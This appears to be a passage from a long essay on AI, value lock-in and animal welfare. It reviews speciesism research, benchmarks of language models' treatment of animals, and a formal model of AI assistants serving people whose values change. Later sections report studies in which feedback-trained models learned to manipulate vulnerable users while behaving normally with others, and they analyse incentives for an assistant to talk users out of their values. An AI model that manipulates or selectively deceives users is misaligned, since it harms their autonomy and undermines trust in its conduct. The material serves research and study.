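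Being needed protects people who can refuse to cooperate, but it doesn't protect farm animals, which can't. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all economic influence to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they can't affect. But the cattle are there because humans need, or at least want, what they produce. A farmer who needs a hen will keep her alive and laying, but her life may still be miserable. Human strangers are therefore in danger if people stop needing each other, while hens might be better off if nobody wanted anything from them.

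### Learning whom to count

Adults who put a low value on animals may have learned to do so. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), by the psychologist Matti Wilks and colleagues, describes two studies in which 622 adults and children aged five to nine were asked to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Almost all the adults would save one human over 100 dogs or pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued one dog's life as much as one person's. The children valued pigs less than dogs, but most still chose ten pigs over one human.

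Wilks and colleagues conclude that the belief in a vast moral gap between humans and animals appears late and that people probably acquire it from their society. The studies are better evidence for the first claim than for the second, because children also become better at reasoning as they grow up, and some may conclude for themselves that a human death destroys more than a dog's. The researchers also compared different people at one time, so today's children might carry their attitudes into adulthood, though this seems unlikely. A child who would let a person drown to save two dogs is not a model of good judgement, so the result matters more for what it implies about whether the belief can change. If people learn most of it from their society, a society that taught something else could weaken or strengthen it.

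The psychologist Luke McGuire and colleagues found a similar pattern among children aged 9 to 11 and two groups of adults in *The Development of Speciesism*. The children were less likely than the adults to classify farm animals as food, and thought that people should treat them better. Something between the ages of about 10 and 20 makes people more likely to see farm animals as food.

AI may become part of this education. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become tutors, companions and advisers to a growing number of people. A tutor that describes pigs as clever animals could leave children with a different view of pigs than one that mentions them only in recipes, and a single AI tutor might teach millions of children. No single parent or school has ever taught that many, so their mistakes and eccentricities partly cancelled out.

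### How eating animals changes what people think of them

Most people dislike hurting animals but eat meat and enjoy it, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. People can ease the discomfort by giving up meat or by deciding that the animals they eat don't have much of a mind.

Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian tested this in 2010 by giving people dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asking them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt obliged to show concern for fewer animals and gave a cow lower moral status. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues found that meat eaters attributed less of a mind to an animal after being reminded that it would be killed for food. People who expected to eat meat within minutes did the same, and the more they denied the animal's mind, the less bad they felt.

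Jared Piazza and Loughnan then tested whether information could correct the bias. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (2016), they told people that an animal was highly intelligent. This raised the moral standing people gave to tapirs and an invented species, but not to pigs. Other participants predicted that learning about pigs' intelligence would make people care more about them, but people who received the information mostly disregarded it.

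These are laboratory studies, mostly of Westerners, and the changes they record may be brief. Mind denial must also be incomplete, since most US adults say that farmed animals feel pain much as humans do. But the experiments are consistent with one another, and they bear on a recurring problem in this subject. A person who thinks pigs have limited minds may have reached that view honestly, or she may hold it because she likes bacon. In the second case, better evidence about pigs will not change her view much while she still eats them, but bacon made without pigs might.

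### What cheap substitutes would do

If AI helps researchers produce meat and eggs without animals, and these taste the same and cost less, Piazza and Loughnan's result leads to an optimistic prediction. Once people no longer eat pigs, they will have no motive to deny that pigs have minds, and will respond to evidence about pigs as they now respond to evidence about tapirs. A related experiment by Boyka Bratanova and colleagues supports this. They described an unfamiliar animal from a distant country, and people thought it less able to suffer if they learned that the locals considered it food, whether or not anyone killed it. That effect could reverse for pigs if people stopped seeing them as food.

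People who credit tapirs with minds still rarely think about them. Cheap substitutes for animal products would remove a reason to deny animals concern, but they would also remove most of the occasions for feeling it. Few people would meet a hen, and campaigners would have no sheds to film. People would stop harming these animals, but that wouldn't make them humane, any more than the man in C. S. Lewis's example is humane for setting no mousetraps when he believes his house has no mice.

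Purchases would also stop revealing anything about concern. The egg shopper switches only if λ, the amount by which she minds each caged dozen, exceeds the extra cost of the alternative. If the substitute were one cent cheaper than a caged dozen, the condition would be

λ > −$0.01,

which someone who cares nothing about hens also meets. Everybody would behave well, and an observer couldn't tell whether anybody cared.

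This would still be an enormous gain for the hens, because a cheap substitute would spare most future birds from life on a factory farm even if no one's attitude improved. But if a fashion for "real" meat came back, or a disaster cut off the supply of substitutes, people who had never had to give up anything for a hen might return to farming without much hesitation, as the Japanese returned to eating meat after 1868. Their untested goodwill towards hens also might not extend to animals they still used, such as laboratory mice.

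The period when substitutes are becoming cheap may matter more than the point when they have replaced farms, because people will still remember what farms were like but will lose less and less by banning them. A legislature could pass a ban then with far less resistance than it would meet today, and the ban could go on protecting hens after most voters had stopped thinking about them. If the legislature waits until the last farms close on their own, nobody may still see the need for a law.

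## How AI trained on present preferences could fix present attitudes

Like a ban on farming, AI might make people's present attitudes last, but it could preserve indifference to hens as easily as concern for them. The argument that it will fix today's attitudes in place has four premises:

1. Training records the judgements of particular people at one time.
2. Those judgements include passing attitudes, which people would otherwise have given up.
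3. AI systems act on the judgements and influence what people think next.
4. Powerful AI could keep the resulting arrangement in place for a very long time.

The conclusion is value lock-in. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since raters in 2026 can't report what raters in 2060 will think. The other premises need evidence, and the last one is about AI that doesn't exist yet.

### How a small majority becomes nearly every answer

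Training can exaggerate the judgements it records. Suppose raters compare two replies to a request for a cheap breakfast, one that mentions the hens and one that doesn't, and 55% prefer the reply without hens. The reward model then gives that reply a lead of about 0.2 points. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the mathematical optimum of further training is

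new odds = old odds × e^(lead / β).

If the original model gave the two replies equally often and β is 0.05, the trained model leaves the hens out of 98% of its answers, odds of about 55 to 1. Users will almost never see the other reply, though nearly half the raters preferred it. With a much stronger penalty (β = 1), 55% of answers would leave the hens out, matching the share of raters who preferred that reply. How much training magnifies a majority therefore depends on β, which developers choose for other reasons, such as keeping the model fluent.

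### A change of mind or a careless answer

The second premise says that some of the judgements are temporary. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady moral judgements are by asking the same people the same questions for up to two weeks. Each question described two imaginary patients who needed the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how many violent crimes they had committed. Participants made 60 of these choices in each session, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions.

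Participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide, which careless clicking alone wouldn't explain.

Keswani and colleagues then trained simple AI models to predict each person's choices. They compared the steadiest participants with those whose answers and apparent way of deciding both changed. The error rate for the unsteady group was 16 percentage points higher when each person had their own model, and 5 points higher when one language model learned from everyone's answers. Predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as people answered more questions after training, and this decline was clear in three of four tests.

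A developer would want to follow a real change of mind and ignore a careless answer, but the two can produce identical data. Suppose raters say twice whether a hen's pain matters. If everyone has a fixed view but gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance that a person's two answers differ is

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

If nobody makes mistakes but 9.5% of people change their minds between the two questions, the same share of answer pairs will differ. Asking a third time helps, because a person who made a mistake will probably return to her first answer, while a person who changed her mind probably won't. But if raters see each question only once, the developer can't tell mistakes from changes of mind.

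Even a lasting change can be ambiguous. About half the participants in the kidney study belonged to groups that came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or just become tired of weighing eight features at once. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

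The study supports the lock-in argument less than its title might suggest. It covered days rather than decades. Random slips by individuals mostly cancel out when thousands of people rate answers, but an attitude that a whole society shares does not, and it would look stable for two weeks. A similar survey in Japan in 1860 would presumably have found steady disapproval of eating beef, only a few years before the taboo began to collapse. History provides better evidence for the second premise, since it shows that attitudes that felt permanent have faded in both directions.

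### What models have absorbed about animals

If training captures present attitudes, language models should treat animals roughly as the societies that wrote their training text do. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) argued early on that a model trained to predict words will reproduce the stereotypes and euphemisms about animals in that text. Later tests mostly support this prediction.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI on 1,003 short statements, such as one praising a new pigskin jacket as soft and durable. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classed statements about using animals for fur as wrong most often (49%) and statements about using them for meat least often (28%), which is roughly how Western opinion ranks these uses.

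These percentages are hard to interpret because every statement in the set was speciesist by design, so a model that always answered "speciesist" would have scored 100%. The researchers also didn't ask people to judge the same statements for comparison. Most people eat meat, so a model that condemns a third of the statements may well be stricter than the average person.

Jotautaitė and colleagues found mixed results where they could compare models with people. They gave seven models a standard speciesism questionnaire, on which higher scores, up to 7, mean stronger speciesism. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans had averaged about 3.6. But in the sinking-boat dilemmas that Wilks and colleagues had used with children and adults, the models favored humans more strongly than the adults did, and nearly always chose to save one human over 100 dogs or pigs.

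A third task suggests that this may be because the models give more weight to mental ability than to species. The task described a human and a chimpanzee who needed the same medicine, and included how mentally capable each was. When the two were equally capable, human participants favoured the human, but every model answered that it was equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee. Giving weight to mental ability might help chimpanzees, but it wouldn't do much for hens.

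The models' treatment of farmed animals was more conventional. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating a pig, cow or chicken, the models complied without objection 59% of the time. They refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. A cat is not obviously more capable of suffering than a pig, so it's hard to see what could explain the difference except the customs of the people whose text and ratings trained the models.

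Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, since renamed ANIMA, is a rival test that scores how well a model reasons about animals. It has 26 questions, and a second language model marks the answers on 13 criteria, such as whether they acknowledge evidence that an animal can feel pain. Of the large commercial models in the first results, GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.72 out of 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.65. Some of the marking is debatable. For example, one answer lost its mark for prejudice because it prioritised saving a wild boar over a farmed pig, on the grounds that farmers can breed another pig.

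A score of 0.72 is also hard to interpret. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* (2026) ran the test on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. The model scored roughly 0.56 when instructed to answer as a follower of Descartes who believes that animals are mindless machines, and roughly 0.84 when instructed to reject speciesism. With neither instruction, it scored 0.79, close to the top of that range, though it often recommended using animals for food and clothing without mentioning their interests. ANIMA seems to rank models in a sensible order, but its scores exaggerate how considerate the models are.

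### What models do when nobody mentions animals

A model whose answers express concern for pigs might still disregard them when it has a task to finish. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents that could search for and buy tickets. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer going to Seville wanted an authentic cultural spectacle, and the choices included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Averaged over the scenarios, an agent that booked at random would avoid exploiting animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19%.

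This doesn't show that the models preferred cruelty. The researchers deliberately wrote the harmful option to fit the customer's request best, and *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* concedes that part of the shortfall may be obedience to the customer. A human travel agent might do no better, but nobody has checked yet. Scores rose by an average of 48 points when the instructions said that the AI agent worked for a company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects.

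The differences between scenarios are more useful for the lock-in argument. The models avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time. Brazilek and colleagues used news reports, web searches and Wikipedia to measure how much public discussion of each activity was about animal welfare. Models did better on activities with more of this discussion (a correlation of 0.58). With only 13 scenarios, this could easily be an overestimate. But if it's right, a model's consideration for camels depends partly on how much attention journalists and campaigners happen to have given them so far, and we wouldn't want to make the result permanent.

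*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested whether models will use extra fuel to spare an animal. Nine models each ran two tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually took 2 more units from a supply that never ran out. One set of instructions told the models to behave as a moral agent would, without mentioning animals. Under those instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met, and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%, sending messages like "Heading over the pig, delivering crops!" All nine models avoided rocks almost perfectly, so they could use the controls.

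When asked to behave morally, five of the six models that Brazilek and colleagues class as reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met, whereas all six killed more than 84% without that request. Models may treat tractors on a grid as a game, even when told that the consequences are real.

Sparing an animal also wasn't always a sign of concern for it. GPT-5.6 Sol went around hay bales as carefully as pigs, and its messages expressed the same worry about damage in both cases. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, which suggests that they were partly protecting the farmer's property.

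These models resemble the egg shopper who votes to protect hens but forgets them in the supermarket. If AI fixes present attitudes, it will probably fix the ones people act on in ordinary tasks, because people who ask it to book a trip or plan a meal usually don't raise any moral question.

### From the model back to the public

The evidence for the third premise is thinner. Jotautaitė and colleagues argue that language models shape attitudes as well as reflecting them, because people use them to learn, write and make decisions, but they didn't test this on users. There is probably some effect. If an AI helps a traveller with no view about bullfighting go to a bullfight, she may come home thinking of it as a normal holiday activity, and her money will have gone to the bullring. People also write with AI, and their text may be used to train the next model.

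It is less clear which way any influence would go. On the questionnaire, the models were a little less speciesist than the American public, so people who discussed animals with them might come to care slightly more. But there are probably many more conversations about planning dinner. People who only used the models for that might not think about animals at all, which could influence opinion against animals.

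### What could hold the arrangement in place

Nothing described so far would make an attitude permanent. People have mostly failed to make their values last, because they died, their successors disagreed or lost interest, or rivals overthrew what they had built. William of Wykeham, for example, required the fellows of New College to pray for him, but he could not enforce this after his death.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can, would remove most of these causes of failure. An AI doesn't have to age or die. Its owners can copy it exactly and compare the copies to catch any drift. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a one in a thousand chance of damage between checks. If the copies settle differences by majority vote, damage survives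 a check only when at least two copies are faulty, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 3 in a million.

Storing more copies would further reduce the risk of the values being lost or corrupted. If a new situation made the founders' intentions unclear, an institution could consult an AI that had kept their values in full detail, instead of arguing over a document. It could also staff itself with AI systems that shared its aims and would never rebel or lose interest, so Wykeham's college would still have the ten chaplains its founder wanted.

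Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This is a claim about what is feasible, and it assumes that people will know how to make AI pursue the aims they give it. The farm game suggests they can't yet do this reliably.

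MacAskill thinks lasting effects are likely enough to plan for. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI seizing power. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists possible causes such as AGI-enforced institutions, global concentration of power, space settlement, and the first people who never die. He isn't very confident that any of this will happen.

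He also uses the idea of a "lock-in escape velocity". If a government can hold on for 20 years, and in that time gets technology that will let it hold on for 50 more, it may preserve its values for ever, even if it didn't start with tools that could do so.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that permanent lock-in needs a power that somehow keeps its own values stable, takes over everywhere and imposes them for ever. He thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario that could produce such a power, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it overwhelms everyone else. He has long doubted that this will happen, and even if it did, he expects alien civilisations to compete with that power in about a billion years. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that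 his main treatment of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he could point only to informal notes by Riedel.

The point about aliens hardly matters for hens, since another thousand years of factory farming would be bad enough. Hanson's other point is serious. The first three premises describe chatbots that companies train on ratings, while the last requires a dominant power with AGI. Today's ratings could affect what that power locks in, because its AI descends from today's models or because its founders grew up talking to those models. But both links are speculative, and much could change before such a power exists.

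### Why today's models fix very little

Developers replace their models quickly. In August 2025, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in *Speciesism in AI* included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Thirteen months later, the farm game used GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. A model that few people use after a year can't by itself keep an attitude from changing.

A model's successor might keep the same attitudes if developers train it in the same way on similar text. Developers could revise those attitudes when they replace the model, but they may not. Jotautaitė and colleagues found no general tendency for newer models to judge speciesism more harshly. Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet judged 30%, 19% and 21% of speciesist statements wrong, and the figure for Google's Gemini models fell by about six percentage points with each version.

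Change can also be sudden and deliberate. CompassionBench, which made the ANIMA test, reported its results through Faunalytics, a publisher of research for animal advocates. Claude Opus 4.5 came last, and its successor, Opus 4.6, came first. CompassionBench believes this is because Anthropic had put an explicit instruction about harm to non-human animals into its constitution, the written principles it uses in training. CompassionBench can't be sure, because Anthropic will have changed other things between versions. The difference between last and first also may not be large, because ANIMA's scale is compressed. Still, written principles mean that a model's attitudes need not be an average of raters' preferences.

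But principles can be easy to weaken. In the farm game, Brazilek and colleagues added four lines about how the tractors worked after the request to behave morally. The share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 killed rose from 3% to 18%, and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash killed rose from 4% to 39%. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. An instruction this easily weakened is a poor way to guarantee either kindness or indifference. A company can also remove a principle after writing it down.

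Many people would also rather have an AI that can follow a good argument than one that repeats what they thought in 2026, and this preference is itself a present attitude. If raters reward answers that take objections seriously and admit uncertainty, training will make that openness more common too, and a system with this attitude fixed in place might help people revise their others. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways of keeping options open. But wanting moral growth in general is easier than wanting a specific change in one's own views. A man who enjoys bacon may sincerely want an AI that helps humanity think better, and still mark down an answer that raises concern for pigs. A system that keeps updating can also get stuck for purely mathematical reasons, when what it has already learned affects the evidence it collects next.

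### Losing the concern that exists

This fragility will reassure people who worry only about lock-in, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks present concern for animals is worth keeping.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to build concern into Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They trained it on about 3,000 machine-written documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports, which linked being a helpful AI with compassion for sentient beings. None of the documents told the model it ought to care. It scored 77% on ANIMA, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and compassionate answers. This isn't a fair test of the two methods, because the first model trained on about 27 times as much relevant text. The effect also carried over to questions about compassion for humans.

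The researchers then trained the model to follow ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 5,000 examples, the advantage had disappeared, although nobody had argued against compassion or decided to remove it. Commercial developers normally use far more examples at this stage, though they could also use far more documents.

A new version of a model could lose its concern for animals in the same way without the company noticing. Customers complain if a new version gets worse at arithmetic, but animals can't report that it has stopped mentioning them. Campaigners can run tests like ANIMA if they have the money, but the results only help if the company listens.

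Society could lose its concern too, either through drift or because concern doesn't help the people who have it to spread. People who expect this may see AI as the best chance hens will ever have of lasting protection. A society that now bans battery cages could have AI enforce the ban, which would then hold whether or not voters in 2126 felt sorry for hens.

### Weighing an early lock-in against a loss

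Whether lock-in is bad for animals depends on what people lock in and on where their values would otherwise have gone. Suppose 0 stands for a future in which people neither help nor harm animals. Fixing present conduct, factory farms included, might be worth −20. If values stay open, concern might grow, for an outcome of +10, or fade, for an outcome of −50. If p is the chance that it grows, staying open is better for animals whenever

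10p − 50(1 − p) > −20,

which means whenever p is above 0.5. The numbers are invented, but they show how a person who finds Singer convincing and a person who finds Hanson convincing could want opposite things for the same hens.

Suppose that AI locked in the way Californians vote rather than the way they shop. If cages disappeared permanently but people still farmed hens, the outcome might be −2. Staying open would then be better only if p were above 0.8, so many people who are fairly hopeful about moral progress would do better to lock in. A designer's choice between learning from what people say and learning from what they do can therefore matter as much as when to stop learning.

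Uncertainty about p favours waiting, because people who leave values open can still fix them later, while people who fix them can't easily undo it. But waiting leaves the decision to later people, and if concern has faded by then, they won't want to preserve it and may choose a worse lock-in. Someone who thinks concern is as likely to rise as to fall therefore has good reason to wait, while someone who is sure it is falling has little.

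A one-sided commitment might avoid the choice. It would forbid people to treat animals worse than they do now but allow better treatment. In the example, the worst outcome would rise from −50 to −20 and the best would stay at +10, so animals would do at least as well as under either an open future or a lock-in of present conduct. People would still have to build an enforcer strong enough to overrule future majorities, and trust that nobody would use it for anything else. Present-day people would also have to write the rule. The US Humane Slaughter Act left out poultry, and a permanent rule with the same gap would exclude chickens for as long as it lasted.

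## Modelling an AI that serves a person whose values change

An AI that keeps learning from people need not lock in their present attitudes. But if a shopper's attitude to hens changes, partly because of the AI, its designers must decide whether it should serve the old attitude or the new one. Most training methods assume that preferences stay the same, so this question doesn't arise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on RLHF, acknowledges that preferences constantly drift. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when designers drop the assumption that preferences are fixed.

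In the opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it for fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling sincerely content, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

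### A decision problem with a changeable person in it

Researchers usually describe an AI's choices with a Markov decision process, a model in which the AI acts step by step and what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action. One fixed reward function scores every step, and the AI looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version has five parts:

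- S, the possible states of the world, such as which eggs are in the shop.
- Θ, the possible outlooks of the person. An outlook, written θ, includes anything that affects her judgements, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as values.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T, the probabilities of each next state and next outlook, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each outlook, which scores a step as the person would if she had that outlook.

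Most importantly, a person can judge events that happen while she has a different outlook. For example, a shopper who cares about hens can say today that she would hate for an AI to talk her out of caring, and that her objection covers the years afterwards, when she would no longer mind.

### The shopper and the soothing assistant

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He starts out wanting never to see them and ends up wanting to see them all the time. The version below replaces Bob with the egg shopper and uses simpler numbers.

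The shopper either cares about hens (C) or is indifferent (N). At each step her AI assistant can soothe her with talk of how contented modern hens are, or do nothing. Soothing makes her next outlook N, and doing nothing makes it C, whatever her outlook is now. The scores are:

| Outlook | Soothing | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about hens (C) | −10 | 0 |
| Indifferent (N) | +10 | 0 |

Suppose she starts at C and the assistant soothes her at all five steps. She has outlook C at the first step and N at the other four, and she is still at N when the conversation ends. The total depends on which outlook supplies the scores:

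outlook of the moment: −10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 30

final outlook: 5 × 10 = 50

first outlook: 5 × (−10) = −50

Doing nothing earns 0 in every case. An assistant designed to serve the person's outlook at each moment, or her final outlook, will therefore talk her out of caring, while one designed to serve her first outlook will leave her alone.

Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every outlook the person could come to have. In symbols, a problem is ambiguous if there is no policy π such that, for every outlook θ in Θ and every other policy π′,

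E_π[Σ R_θ] ≥ E_π′[Σ R_θ],

where E_π[Σ R_θ] is the expected total score under π, with θ judging every step. Here the best policy according to C is never to soothe, and the best according to N is always to soothe.

The numbers don't imply that the caring shopper is right or that the assistant is manipulating her, though many people will find both obvious. Carroll and colleagues make the point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, but many people who would protect Bob from the AI would let it nudge Diana. If the shopper's scores instead belonged to a man tormented by the thought that carrots feel pain, soothing him would seem kind. A rule based only on the scores and probabilities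 can't give the intuitive answer in all these cases.

### Eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. In the table, R(t, θ) is the score that outlook θ gives to step t. The person's outlook is θ_0 at first, θ_t at step t, and θ_H after the last step. The policy of always doing nothing is π_0, and q_t(θ) is the probability that she would have outlook θ at step t under that policy. Sums run over all the steps, and the AI maximises their expected value.

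| Objective | Formula | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t, θ_t) | The person living through each moment judges it | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ R(t, θ_H) | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing if the AI wins her over in the end |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t, θ_0) | The AI can't raise its score by changing the judge | It can lock in her first outlook, or make her miserable for the sake of an old goal |
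| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ q_t(θ) R(t, θ) | Her values can develop as they would have without AI | It accepts any change that would have happened anyway, good or bad |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t, θ_t), using only policies that give her outlooks the same probabilities over time as π_0 | It rules out influence on her outlook | It rules out helpful influence too, and may leave little except inaction |
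| Myopic reward | R(t, θ_t), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future won't invest in changing her | Influence that pays immediately remains, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t, θ_p) for one chosen outlook θ_p | It works if the designer knows which outlook is right | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still move her away from θ_p |
| ParetoUD | A policy π with E_π[Σ R_θ] ≥ E_π_0[Σ R_θ] for every θ, and no better policy that also passes | No version of her does worse than without the AI | If her possible outlooks disagree sharply, only π_0 may pass |

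If the shopper starts out caring, the assistant soothes her under the real-time and final rules, and under a privileged rule only if the designer privileges indifference. It leaves her alone under the other five rules. If she starts out indifferent, the assistant also soothes her at every step under the initial and myopic rules, which protected her concern in the first case only because she started with it.

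Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It is a one-person version of the lock-in that people worry about for whole societies. Five steps of soothing earn 50 when judged by her first outlook, N, so the assistant keeps her indifferent, although she would have cared by the second step if it had left her alone. If a film of a laying shed made her care, the assistant would soothe her back into indifference. Asking her again from time to time might not help, because she would be indifferent when asked and would tell the assistant to carry on.

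But the initial rule doesn't always preserve the first outlook. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because he would have approved when he set the goal.

### How current training compares

Existing methods resemble some of these rules. Systems that recommend videos or posts by maximising clicks over time use something like real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's outlook at that moment. RLHF is closer to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them can score higher. Developers come close to initial reward if they fit a reward model to a user's present judgements and then train an AI on it over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues say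 these matches depend on simplifications, and they also list RLHF under myopic reward.

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI's policy influences a person if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of her outlooks over time. A rule creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best under that rule does so, even if only as a side effect.

How far ahead the AI looks can affect the incentive. Under the real-time rule, soothing a caring shopper for H steps earns

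−10 + 10(H − 1) = 10(H − 2).

The assistant loses by soothing her once, breaks even over two steps and gains over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the person has two possible outlooks and can't change back. If her long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that looks far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

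Making the AI short-sighted doesn't solve the problem, because some ways of influencing people earn it a reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but lowers users' opinion of the recommendations afterwards. An AI that looks only one step ahead will keep choosing clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may stop. Under the final rule, the assistant would soothe the shopper even in a one-step conversation, because she would be indifferent by the time she judged it.

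These incentives matter only if models learn to exploit them in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users told the model, which was playing a therapist, that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and they rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the rest. Mixing in safety training had little effect, and using another AI to filter out bad conversations sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

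The simulation made vulnerable users easier to identify than they would be in life, because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Still, it shows that a model trained on ratings can learn to treat people differently according to how easy they are to win over.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from real users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. In its example of a distorted value judgement, a person knows that a forest matters ecologically, but an AI unconsciously pressures them into thinking that economic needs should come first. The soothing assistant distorts a person's judgement about hens in the same way. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared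 in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. A developer who trained on such ratings could make the problem worse. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and some may want to defer to an AI. A few users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs. Their later judgement was probably better than their first. Cases like this make the final rule attractive, but the rule goes wrong when the AI has also changed the later judgement.

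### If concern would have faded anyway

So far, the shopper example favours rules that use doing nothing as their standard, because she goes on caring about hens if the assistant leaves her alone. Suppose instead that without AI she would care for two steps and then gradually forget about them, giving the outlooks C, C, N, N, N, and that the assistant can keep her caring by reminding her. A reminder scores +10 under C and −10 under N.

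The natural shifts rule judges each step by the outlook she would have had without the assistant. Reminding her at every step therefore earns

10 + 10 − 10 − 10 − 10 = −10.

The assistant does best by reminding her twice and then soothing her three times, for a total of 50. It stops reminding her just when she starts to need help to keep her concern. The constrained rule also forbids any reminder that would keep her caring beyond the second step, because that would change the path of her outlooks.

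An AI built on either rule would go along with a natural loss of concern. Whether this is a fault depends on why she would have stopped caring. If she had studied hens carefully and concluded that they feel nothing, she might reasonably want her assistant to accept the change. If she had stopped caring only because she was busy, she might wish it had reminded her. Both rules treat the two cases alike because they use only the probabilities of her outlooks, not her reasons for them.

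It can also be hard to define "without AI". A recommendation system has to show something, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. As AI tutors and companions become common, perhaps nobody will know what a person's values would have been without them.

### When every outlook must approve

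ParetoUD is meant to avoid favouring any one of the outlooks a person could have. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every one of those outlooks. Among these policies, the AI looks for one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better according to one outlook and at least as good according to all the rest.

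In the original example, soothing the shopper k times scores −10k according to C and +10k according to N. Since doing nothing scores 0, C approves only if

−10k ≥ 0,

which means that k must be zero. Reminders fail for the opposite reason, because N objects to them. The assistant can neither talk her out of her concern nor help her keep it.

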